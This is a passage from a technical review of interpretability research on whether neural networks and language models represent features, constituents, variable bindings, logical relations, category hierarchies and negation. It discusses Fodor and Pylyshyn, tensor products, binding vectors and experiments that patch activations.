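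Concepts that need several dimensions cause a related problem. Richness would require texts that activate one coordinate of the days-of-the-week circle without the other, at many strengths and together with every choice of other features, but Monday is the only day on that circle with a coordinate of zero. Peng and colleagues suggest that curves are compatible with their theory because separate features can trace a curve if their values are correlated. They found small groups of latents that recovered curves for dates and colours. This shows that a list of directions can describe a curve, but their uniqueness theorem doesn't apply when the values depend on each other this way.

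Finally, the tests used embedding models. A generative model uses its activation vectors for further processing, so its features may follow different rules. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents were active more than twice as often as unstable ones, which gives the theory some indirect support.

Comparing the two embedding models bears more directly on premise 3. Their largest SAEs shared about 11,000 latents when a match required the latents' activations to have a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 when it required 0.5. The shared latents included one for mechanical bearings and one for trade tariffs. Separately trained models can therefore have thousands of specific features in common. But 11,000 is only about 8% of each dictionary, so Peng and colleagues' suggestion that all such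 models draw on one shared set of atomic features remains speculative.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study uniqueness without assuming anything about directions or sparsity. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that the value of his determines the value of hers.

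Suppose a machine prints tickets in pairs. The two tickets in a pair are always the same colour, red or blue, and each has its own random digit. Alice explains the connection between them by their colour, which satisfies two conditions. The first, mediation, is that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the variable. If we know that a pair is red, the first ticket tells us nothing more about the second. The second, redundancy, is that either observation alone determines the variable, and we can indeed read the colour from either ticket. For a hidden variable Λ, the conditions are:

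$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Bob's variable only has to satisfy mediation. For example, he might use the colour together with the digit on the first ticket. Alice's variable is then a function of his, since we can ignore the digit, but his is not a function of hers.

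Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds in general. Bob's variable must capture everything the two observations have in common, and Alice's can be read from either observation, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. They also prove that if Alice's variable satisfies mediation, it must satisfy redundancy to guarantee this result, because Bob could use either ticket itself as his variable, so Alice's has to be a function of each. If both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other.

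An exact natural latent often doesn't exist, but the theorem also has an approximate form. In one example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch predicts the first batch's majority almost perfectly, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about the majority by at most about 0.12 bits.

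The same reasoning applies to language models if X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of a text. If a model predicts the second half as well as the first half allows, its internal state after reading the first half satisfies mediation, because that state contains everything in the first half that bears on the second. If either half alone is enough to tell whether the text is about dogs, then the state must also determine this in any model that predicts this well, whatever its seed or architecture. Real models only approximate this ideal, but the result is a reason to expect networks trained on the same data to share information about such properties, contrary to the second part of premise 3.

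The two halves of a text usually share a language, an author and a style as well as a topic, so "about dogs" does not satisfy mediation by itself. If each half is enough to determine all of these properties, and nothing else connects the halves, the natural latent is the whole bundle rather than any single property. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem fixes that bundle only up to relabelling, so any code that gives each combination of values its own label is equally valid. Two models could therefore have the same natural latent even if one represented topic and language along separate directions and the other used an arbitrary code for each combination.

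## Why logical relationships need more than a list of features

Suppose we had a complete and correct list of a network's features and could read every one without error. The features for Ann, Bob and loving would be active for both "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann", so we couldn't tell from the list who loves whom. If the vector for Ann is (1, 0) and Bob's is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) for both sentences, and adding the same "loves" vector to each doesn't distinguish them.

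One possible fix is to use features that include each person's role, such as "Ann as lover" and "Bob as loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a similar proposal and found that it fails when two clauses are represented at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would activate the same six features: John and Bill as subjects, Mary and Sally as objects, loving, and hating.

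We could use a separate feature for each combination of two names and a verb, such as "John as the one who loves Mary". With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, that would take 100 million features. Even then, the list wouldn't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The 1988 argument behind premise 4 has four steps:

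1. Thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and that each part means the same in both. These parts are called constituents.
3. Representations in neural networks have no constituents.
4. Someone could build a network that does have them, but it would only be a way of implementing a symbol system.

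Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first step by imagining someone who learns English from a huge phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, a gap that no native speaker has. Fodor and Pylyshyn also expect that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They offer this as a bet and report no experiment.

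The second step explains why our knowledge doesn't have the gaps that a phrase-book speaker's does. Idioms fit this explanation. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help us understand "kicked the bucket", because the words don't have their usual meanings there. Fodor and Pylyshyn require only that a word make "approximately the same semantic contribution" wherever it occurs, so Smolensky's patterns for coffee might meet this requirement even though they fail Davies's stricter one.

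To illustrate the third step, they compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. This works for any P and Q, however long, because the machine responds to the expression's form. The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" activates a node labelled "A". The "A" in "A and B" is only part of the label, not part of the node, and the network would behave the same if we swapped the labels. To infer C from "C and D", the network needs another pair of connected nodes.

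Replacing each node with a pattern over many units doesn't change this. A pattern has parts, but they need not be constituents. The pattern for a cup might include a unit that represents having a handle, which is a property of cups. "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary" in a different way, because it fills a position that "Sally" could fill instead.

McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* presents the last two steps as a dilemma for anyone who offers neural networks as a theory of the mind. If networks can't explain why thought is systematic, the theory is inadequate. If they explain it by implementing a language-like system of symbols, they aren't an alternative to that system.

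The second half of the dilemma is a problem only for the theory of mind. A network that implements a symbol system contains discrete items with logical relationships, so an interpretability researcher would welcome finding one. Premise 4 therefore depends on the third step. Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence for that step was that they knew of nobody who had worked out how a network could have real constituents.

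### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky worked out such a scheme soon afterwards. It represents each role in a relationship, and whatever fills that role, as vectors. It binds the two by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers called a tensor product. Adding the tables for all the roles gives the representation of the whole sentence.

Let Ann be (1, 0) and Bob (0, 1), as before. Let the role of lover be (1, 0) and the role of loved be (0, 1). If the rows stand for the entries of the name and the columns for the entries of the role, "Ann loves Bob" is:

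$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Ann as lover}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Bob as loved}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

"Bob loves Ann" is:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Bob as lover}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Ann as loved}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences now have different representations, although both use the same vectors for Ann and Bob. To find out who the lover is, we multiply the matrix by the vector for that role:

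$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\text{Ann}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\text{Bob}$$

A network can hold the four numbers in four units and do the multiplication with ordinary weights. The answer is exact if the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the role vectors overlap, the fillers interfere with one another, as features do in superposition.

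The scheme needs many more units for longer sentences. Suppose we add the matrices for "Ann loves Bob" and "Carl loves Dora". If we ask for the lover, we get Ann plus Carl, and if we ask for the loved, we get Bob plus Dora, so we lose track of who loves whom. We can fix this by binding each matrix to a further role, such as "first clause" or "second clause", but each new kind of role multiplies the size. With 100 numbers per name, 10 roles and 10 clauses, we need 10,000 units.

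Fodor and McLaughlin rejected this solution in 1990. Anyone who writes "Ann loves Bob" has to write "Ann", so the word is present and can have effects. But a network can contain the matrix for the whole sentence without the vector for Ann being active anywhere. In their view, the constituents appear only in our equation for the matrix, and something that isn't present in the network can't cause its behaviour or explain why that behaviour is systematic.

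The example with Ann and Bob makes the objection look weaker than it is, because the first column of the matrix happens to be the lover's vector. With other role vectors, each number could mix contributions from both people. Even in this example, the matrix doesn't determine its constituents:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

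The first matrix on the right puts the filler (0.6, 0.8) in the role (0.6, 0.8), and the second puts (−0.8, 0.6) in the role (−0.8, 0.6). Nothing in the matrix for "Ann loves Bob" makes Ann one of its constituents while ruling out (0.6, 0.8).

Meaning can help here. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* points out that the content of "Mary loves John" depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor". Likewise, the content of our matrix depends on what (1, 0) stands for, but not on (0.6, 0.8), which doesn't stand for anyone. But Fodor and McLaughlin's objection is about causes, so to answer it we have to look at how the rest of the network uses the matrix.

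Suppose a later layer has weights that multiply the matrix by the lover role. Its values depend on who the lover is and on nothing else. If we subtract "Ann as lover" from the matrix and add "Bob as lover", we get:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The later layer now gives Bob as the lover, while a layer that reads the other role still gives Bob as the loved. We have changed the sentence to "Bob loves Bob" by replacing one constituent. This works for any perpendicular roles of length 1, even if they spread each constituent over all the units. The lover therefore has its own effect on what happens next, as customer_age does on whether the shop shows the wine page. That seems to be enough to make it a cause, but only in networks whose later layers read the matrix this way.

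Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that showing how a network could be systematic isn't enough, since the challenge is to explain why minds always are. Nothing in a network's design prevents it from using one vector for Ann as lover and an unrelated one for Ann as loved. But a symbolic grammar can also allow "Ann" only as a subject, so symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. In both cases, something else has to prevent such gaps, and for a trained network it might be the training.

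Premise 4 is therefore wrong if it means that networks can't have constituents. Only experiments can show whether trained networks do have them.

### Two identical cups

Roles distinguish Ann from Bob only if the two have different vectors. Suppose two identical white cups are on a table, and someone puts sugar in one of them. The features "cup", "white" and "sugar" are active whether one cup contains sugar or both do. A higher value for "cup" might record that there are two, but it wouldn't show which one has the sugar. The shop's software avoids this problem by giving each customer a number. Two customers with the same name, age and postcode then have separate records, and a purchase by one changes only that customer's record.

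Gary Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that a mind also needs records for individuals that are separate from its representations of kinds. A list of properties may describe a kind, such as cups, but two individuals can share every property on the list. An individual can also lose a property and remain the same individual. For example, a white cup painted blue is still the same cup. Marcus criticized many networks of the time for representing individuals only by their properties, the same way they represented kinds.

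Tensor products can supply the missing records if we replace "lover" and "loved" with two slots:

$$(\text{cup}+\text{white}+\text{sugar})\otimes\text{slot}_1\;+\;(\text{cup}+\text{white})\otimes\text{slot}_2$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the multiplication that binds a filler to a role. The slot vectors only keep the two records apart, as customer numbers do, and don't represent any property of the cups.

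The philosopher W. V. Quine held that representing objects requires an apparatus of identity, which includes plurals and words such as "same", "another", "every" and "some". Without it, a person could respond to cup-like appearances much as they respond to water, but couldn't think of one cup as distinct from another. Some philosophers conclude that networks that learn by similarity need this apparatus added. They argue that a red triangle resembles a red square in colour and a green triangle in shape, so a network would have to know what colour is before it could group things by colour.

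Contrary to that argument, a network can learn to compare things by colour without already having a concept of colour. Training can produce weights that respond to colour and ignore shape, and because the same weights apply to every input, the respect in which things count as similar stays fixed. The cups are a harder case because they are alike in every respect, so no measure of similarity can separate them. A network does need something extra to tell them apart, although slots inside the network could provide it.

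Similarity causes trouble even for items that differ. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Semanticity*, analysed a model that sees two items and then a third, the probe. In one task it must choose the item more similar to the probe. In the other, the probe is one of the two items and the model must identify which. The model counts two things as similar if they are within a certain distance of each other, and guesses if both items or neither qualify. If b is the share of all possible items within that distance of a given item, and the items are evenly spread, the chances of success are:

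$$p_{\text{similarity}}=\tfrac12+b-b^2\qquad p_{\text{identification}}=1-\tfrac{b}{2}$$

When b is close to 0, the model identifies items almost perfectly but performs at chance on similarity. When b is one half, it succeeds 75% of the time at both, which is the best it can do on similarity. If b stays at one half but there are ten items instead of two, the identification rate drops to about 20%. Nurisso and colleagues found the same kind of limit in trained networks, from a very small one to large models that process images and text.

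The equations assume that the model distinguishes items only by similarity. A network that gave each item its own slot could have both abilities, so failures of this kind suggest that a network isn't using slots, or isn't using them reliably.

### Learning the rule "these two are the same"

Even if a system stores separate records, it has to be able to compare them. A program does this with one instruction that tests whether two values are equal, whatever they are. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) investigates whether a network can learn such a rule from examples. If people hear that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and AG, LM, GL and MA are bad, most will immediately judge that YY is good and YZ is bad, though neither Y nor Z appeared in the examples.

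Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove that many networks can't make this judgement. Let D be the training data and L(D, w) the rating that a network trained on D gives to the word w. Let τ be the operation that swaps Y and Z whenever either is the second letter, so that τ(YY) is YZ. Then:

$$L(D,\tau(w))=L(\tau(D),\tau(w))=L(D,w)$$

The first step holds because neither letter appears in the training data, so swapping them leaves the data unchanged. The second holds if the training method has no built-in bias toward either letter, meaning that swapping them in both the training data and the test word does not change the rating. YY and YZ therefore get the same rating.

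The second condition depends on how the network receives its letters. With a one-hot code, a local code that gives each letter its own input unit, the units for Y and Z are zero throughout training. The weights from those units therefore stay random, apart from any general penalty that shrinks them. After a single training run, the network might rate YY higher than YZ by chance, but over many runs the two words have the same distribution of ratings. The proof also covers other codes in which the letters' vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to each other.

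In the experiments, networks with one to three hidden layers learned from the 24 words AA to XX and from 48 words with two different letters. Brugiapaglia and colleagues repeated the training 40 times for each of three codes:

| Code for each letter | Ratings of new words |
|---|---|
| one-hot | no sign of the rule |
| random vectors at right angles | no sign of the rule |
| three of 26 units on, chosen at random | YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY |

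The third code is distributed, so Y shares some of its units with letters that the network has seen, and part of what the network learned about those letters carries over to Y. The network succeeded only partially, and recurrent networks, which read the letters one at a time, did worse. Brugiapaglia and colleagues also show how to construct pairs of vectors on which the network fails under any code, though those vectors may not represent letters.

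In an experiment with handwritten digits, one network classified each image by giving a probability for each of the ten digits, and a second compared the probabilities for two images. The second network learned from the digits 0 to 7 and was tested on 8 and 9. Surprisingly, it did better when the classifier was barely trained. A well-trained classifier puts nearly all the probability on one digit, which is close to a one-hot code.

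These results suggest that representing items discretely is not enough to represent logical relationships between them. The one-hot code has the most separable and addressable items, but networks that used it learned nothing about sameness that applied to new letters. Marcus had claimed that a system needs variables to learn rules of this kind. Brugiapaglia and colleagues leave readers to decide whether the partial success of distributed codes is an exception to this claim.

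The experimental conditions differ greatly from those of a language model, which rarely processes a token that was absent from its training data. The experiments also didn't test transformers, whose attention layers directly compare the vectors of different tokens.

### How composition can mislead a search for features

If a network does combine features into relationships, a method that assumes a plain sum may misdescribe it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, explain how this could happen when a network stores an ordered pair (x, y) as:

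$$r = Ax + By$$

Here A and B are fixed matrices, one for each position. The tensor product for Ann and Bob is a simple case. If we write its two columns one after the other, A puts the lover's vector in the first two units and B puts the loved person's vector in the last two. "Ann loves Bob" is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and "Bob loves Ann" is (0, 1, 1, 0). Random matrices would also keep x and y apart, with some interference, so the positions don't need separate units.

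A sparse autoencoder trained on many such pairs would probably find two latents for each name. Ann as lover is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Ann as loved is (0, 0, 1, 0). These directions are at right angles, so a researcher comparing them would see no connection, even though both come from the same vector for Ann. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo" features. Lists of three items would produce three latents per name, and tree-like structures could produce more. A researcher who looked for Ann in a single direction might wrongly conclude that the network has no general concept of her. Someone who knew A and B could match each echo with its original.

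Echoes could also make it harder to change a network's behaviour. Suppose that each token's vector combines information about the current word with a copy of the previous word's vector multiplied by a matrix A, and that a direction v marks toxic language. Toxicity then appears along v for the current word and along Av for the previous one. A researcher who looks only at the last word of each prompt, which might itself be harmless, could find that Av predicts toxic replies very well. But removing Av would leave v in place, and v might have more influence on the next word. In that case, the direction that best predicts toxic replies would be the wrong one to remove to prevent them. Other researchers have reported such mismatches in real models, but Wattenberg and Viégas call their explanation speculative and say nobody yet knows whether real networks behave like their idealised case.

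Researchers can also make the opposite error and overlook something that is there. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a network might bind items by giving them identifying vectors, which work like the slots for the two cups. Such a vector wouldn't correspond to any property of the input or output. The first slot could hold a cup in one text, a cat in another and a customer in a third. A researcher who tried to label the latent for that slot from the texts that activate it would find no common subject, and might discard the latent as noise even though it kept the two cups apart.

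## Evidence of variables and logical relations in trained language models

Tensor products show that a network could represent who loves whom, but not whether training produces anything similar. To test this, researchers often run a model on two slightly different texts and copy some activations from one run into the other, which is called patching. If the copied activations hold a particular variable, the model's answer should change as though only that variable had changed.

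### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the language model LLaMA-30b texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model marks each pair. The vectors for "Alice" and "France" carry marks for the first pair, and the vectors for "Bob" and "Thailand" carry marks for the second. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose mark goes with Bob's. If the model simply adds the mark, then:

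$$\text{vector for a country in pair } k \;=\; f(\text{country}) + b_k$$

The first term depends only on the country, and the second, the binding vector, depends only on the pair. Over many texts, the same countries appear in both pairs, so subtracting the average country vector for pair 1 from the average for pair 2 leaves b₂ − b₁. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand. This should swap the two binding vectors without changing the countries. They did the same for the names.

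| Marks exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| the countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| the names' | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| none, but random vectors added to the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |

"Correct" means matching the original text. After either exchange alone, the model almost always put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging both sets of marks restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so the effect depends on the vectors' direction.

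The marks also worked outside the texts they came from. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the marks with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with marks from the same task, 0.80 with marks from a task about fruit, 0.71 with marks from one about coloured shapes, and 0.47 with marks from short biographies. Guessing would give 0.33.

Binding vectors therefore do well on most of the four demands. A researcher can change which country goes with Alice without changing either item, and can recognise much the same mark in a different task. Binding vectors also provide the kind of slot that the two identical cups required. But they are less distinct than customer numbers. Mixtures of two marks often also worked as marks, and when two marks were close together, the model could hardly distinguish the pairs. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering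 task in which the model bound items differently.

The variables described so far exist only while the model processes a prompt. The activations for one text link Alice to France, but nothing in the weights does. These variables are also stored differently from those in the shop's program, where the value 34 sits at the address for customer_age. A language model reads from left to right, so it computes the vector for "Alice" before it reaches "France", and that vector can't contain the country. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the vector can still work as an address that a later vector links to the value. So even if a researcher can't read the country from Alice's vector, the model may still use that vector to find it.

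### Looking up an item by order, content or pointer

Later researchers proposed that the mark records the order of mention, so the model looks up "the second pair". This proposal explained the answers well for texts with two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested it on lists of up to 20 groups, using nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

They designed pairs of texts for which different lookup methods give different answers. Here is one of their examples:

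| Text | Who loves what, in order | Question |
|---|---|---|
| first | Ann: ale; Joe: jam; Pete: pie; Tim: tea | What does Tim love? |
| second | Joe: ale; Ann: pie; Pete: jam; Tim: tea | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the activation vector for the last token of the second text into the model's run on the first text. If that vector holds "the second pair", the model should answer "jam", because Joe and jam come second in the first text. If it holds the name Ann, the model should answer "ale". If it holds a pointer to the second text's answer, the model should answer "pie".

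Lookup by order, by name and by pointer all occurred. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and lists of 20 groups, order determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position, apparently because the model located that position only approximately. Lookup by name or by pointer was more precise.

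A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text to make its answer "cod", a word that did not occur in the first. Copying the vector at the usual layer no longer made the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The vector at the earlier layer therefore held something that the model still had to look up, as a program looks up the value stored at an address.

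Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three methods in one formula, with a broad peak around the position in the list and a sharp peak for each of the other two. Its predictions of the Gemma model's answers after patching scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Using position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for giving every item the same probability. These scores compare averages over many interventions, so they show how well the formula predicts the model's general behavior, not whether it predicts each answer.

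Several studies support the view that networks use a mix of methods to bind items. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found, in a Gemma model of the same size, that order explains the answers well at the edges of a list but much less well in the middle. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separated order from content within the space that a transformer uses to compare tokens. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text mainly used order, while models also trained on images mainly matched content, even when both were answering questions about text. Networks can thus bind the same items in different ways, depending on their training.

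Binding is therefore harder to change by editing a single signal than the experiments with two pairs suggested. If a researcher changes only the order mark in a long list, the name and the pointer may stay in place and can still lead the model to the original answer.

A model may also not keep a running record, unlike the shop's program, which updates a customer's record after every purchase. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied texts in which the contents of boxes change, and found that models tend to gather the relevant information about a box when asked about it. They don't seem to update a full list of boxes and contents as they read. A correct answer about the final state of a box is therefore weak evidence that the model had a variable for that box all along.

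### Attention heads that work with variables

Binding connects particular items, but a rule such as "the third item repeats the first" has to work for any items. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama3-70B could apply such rules. They used two patterns: ABA, in which the last token repeats the first, and ABB, in which it repeats the second. Each prompt contained two complete examples made of random tokens, followed by the first two tokens of a third example. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

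Yang and colleagues attribute this success to three groups of attention heads. An attention head compares a token's vector with those of earlier tokens and copies information from the ones that match best.

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens within an example. In "cat pen cat", they replace the last "cat" with a vector for the variable A, because it matches the first token.
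2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the variables in the complete examples to predict which variable comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the token that plays this role in the unfinished example and copy it.

To test the first stage, Yang and colleagues compared examples like "cat pen cat" and "pen cat cat". The last token is the same in both, but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. Given the unfinished example "cup sky", the first pattern continues with "cup" and the second with "sky". Patching the early heads' outputs from one context into the other moved the model towards the other pattern's answer. When they disabled the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost all the model's heads were disabled.

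The variables were not perfectly abstract. The heads' outputs were most similar when two tokens had the same role, but also somewhat similar when the tokens themselves were the same. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is identical.

The task is also ambiguous, because the last token of an example is an A exactly when the rule is ABA. A vector that stands for "this token is an A" would therefore pass many of the same tests as one that stands for "the rule here is ABA". The second would be a label for the whole task, not a variable that the model could use in other rules. This second possibility matters because the symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce "function vectors", which other researchers had identified as representations of a task. The two scores for each head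 had a correlation of 0.82. The retrieval heads are better evidence for variables, since they have to find the item with the right role, whatever that item is.

### Correct answers with and without a variable

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks, mostly GPT-2-style transformers, from scratch on the same two patterns, ABA and ABB, with one complete example per prompt. For each pattern, they computed the average activation at the example's last token. They then subtracted one pattern's average and added the other's. The "flip rate" is how often this made the model give the other rule's answer.

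| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 different tokens, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 different tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more different tokens, 2 rules | close to 100% |

The models in the second row reached 95% accuracy and completed new prompts correctly, yet exchanging the supposed variable almost never changed their answers. They seem to have relied on statistics about particular tokens. If each of the 100 tokens had kept the same role throughout training, the models failed when those roles were reversed. Models with larger vocabularies passed the same test.

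A low flip rate doesn't prove that a model has no variable, since the variable might not lie along the difference between two averages. But the failure on reversed roles supports the conclusion that a model can behave correctly without using the rule. When Li and Webb kept training the models with few tokens long after those models had learned to answer correctly, the flip rate rose sharply. So two copies of a model that answer equally well could differ in whether they contain the variable, depending on when training stopped.

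Attention isn't necessary, since a network without it also reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though nobody yet knows how that network implements the rule. The transformers reproduced only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama. They applied the rule by rotating the vectors for the two query tokens so that the correct one ended up where the output layer reads it. So networks can have a similar variable but use it differently, and whether we call their mechanisms the same depends on how much of the computation we include.

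Li and Webb also trained models to match people with attributes, as in the work on binding vectors. Exchanging the marks succeeded 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens and nearly always with larger vocabularies. Varied data seems to lead networks to separate a role from whatever fills it, because memorising the combinations works less well.

### Learning to follow assignments

The closest published match to the variables in the shop's program comes from Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 short programs. Each had 16 assignments and a query. A shorter example would be:

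$$k=2,\quad j=k,\quad w=j,\quad \text{query } w$$

To answer 2, the model must follow w to j, j to k, and k to the number. The real programs needed up to four such steps and contained other assignments that did not affect the answer.

The model learned in three stages. At first, it learned only to answer with a digit, and got about 12% right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it learned to choose the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which was often right because the numbers at the end of long chains tended to come early. Later, accuracy rose again, eventually to more than 99.9% on programs it had not seen.

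To trace the value through the trained model, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the end of a chain and patched activations from the changed program into the model's run on the original. When the early lines didn't contain the answer, the new number moved along the chain from one assignment to the next through successive layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps. We would expect this reuse if the model had learned a general way to follow an assignment, but not if it had memorised each kind of chain separately.

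They also looked for separate places where the model stores names and values. Of the 256 directions in the activation space, they selected the 10 that best predicted the number on a line and the 26 that best predicted the variable's name. Swapping only the activations along the number directions between two programs had the expected effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping only those along the name directions did so 87.08% of the time. The model had therefore learned to store a name and its value in one shared list of numbers so that each could be accessed separately, although the architecture reserves no place for either.

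The model also kept using the shortcut from the second stage when the answer was on the first line, and patching that shortcut still worked more than 80% of the time. For chains of four steps, patching could not trace the signal past the second assignment, although the model answered these programs correctly too. A model can therefore be right almost every time even though the variables researchers have found explain only part of what it does. This model was also trained only on programs with 26 names and ten values, so the result shows that training can produce variables, but not how often they occur in general language models.

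### Categories and subcategories

The variables so far last only as long as the prompt. A concept such as "dog" has to persist in the weights, and so does the fact that every dog is an animal. Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, predicted how models arrange such concepts. The step from a category to one of its subcategories should be at right angles to the vector for the category. For example:

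$$\text{animal}=(2,0),\qquad \text{dog}=(2,1),\qquad \text{cat}=(2,-1)$$

The step from animal to dog is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0), so changing dog to cat doesn't change how strongly the vector represents "animal". As in Hinton and colleagues' example of the apes, anything that detects the general category also detects its members, without a separate rule.

Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on how we measure angles. The theorems about language models with identical predictions guarantee only that their last-layer vectors are related by a linear map, which can change every angle. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by first rescaling the space according to how the model's token vectors vary, which makes the angles the same in any two models related by such a map. The rescaling matters in practice. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*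 (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on token vectors without it and found no coherent meaning in the features the autoencoder learned.

The method of measurement also produces some right angles by itself. Suppose we define the vector for "animal" as the average of the vectors for dogs, cats and horses. The steps from this average to the three animals must add up to zero, so their dot products with the average also add up to zero. The same would be true of three unrelated words, so a convincing test has to compare real categories with arbitrary groups of words.

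*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) accepts that the hierarchical arrangement is real but derives it from how often words appear near one another in text, without assuming that concepts are exactly perpendicular. It finds that the same pattern extends well to language models. If this explanation is right, the geometry is weak evidence that a model represents "is a kind of" as a logical relation. Words for dogs and animals occur in similar texts, and a model could learn that similarity without distinguishing "every dog is an animal" from "dogs and animals often come up together".

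This arrangement still has logical consequences if later layers use it, because a component that responds to the animal direction will also respond to "dog" every time. But this works only for implications built into the vectors. A rule such as "if the alarm rings, the door locks" might appear for the first time in a prompt. To reason from it, a model needs a way to connect any two statements, which the position of "dog" relative to "animal" doesn't provide.

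### Negation

The colour-and-shape code from the start of the report couldn't express "not red". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) considered two ways that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B might process negation. An attention head could find the negated word and suppress everything related to it, or the model could construct a new vector for the whole phrase, so that "not gas" directly promotes liquids and solids. They found both mechanisms in both models, and the second was more prominent.

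Suppression is closer to a separate "not", because the same operation could apply to any word. Constructing a vector for "not gas" works well when there are a few familiar alternatives, but it is less clear what vector to construct for "not Tuesday's meeting". To show that the model has a general "not", researchers would need to find a part of the constructed vector that recurs, with the same effect, when other words are negated.

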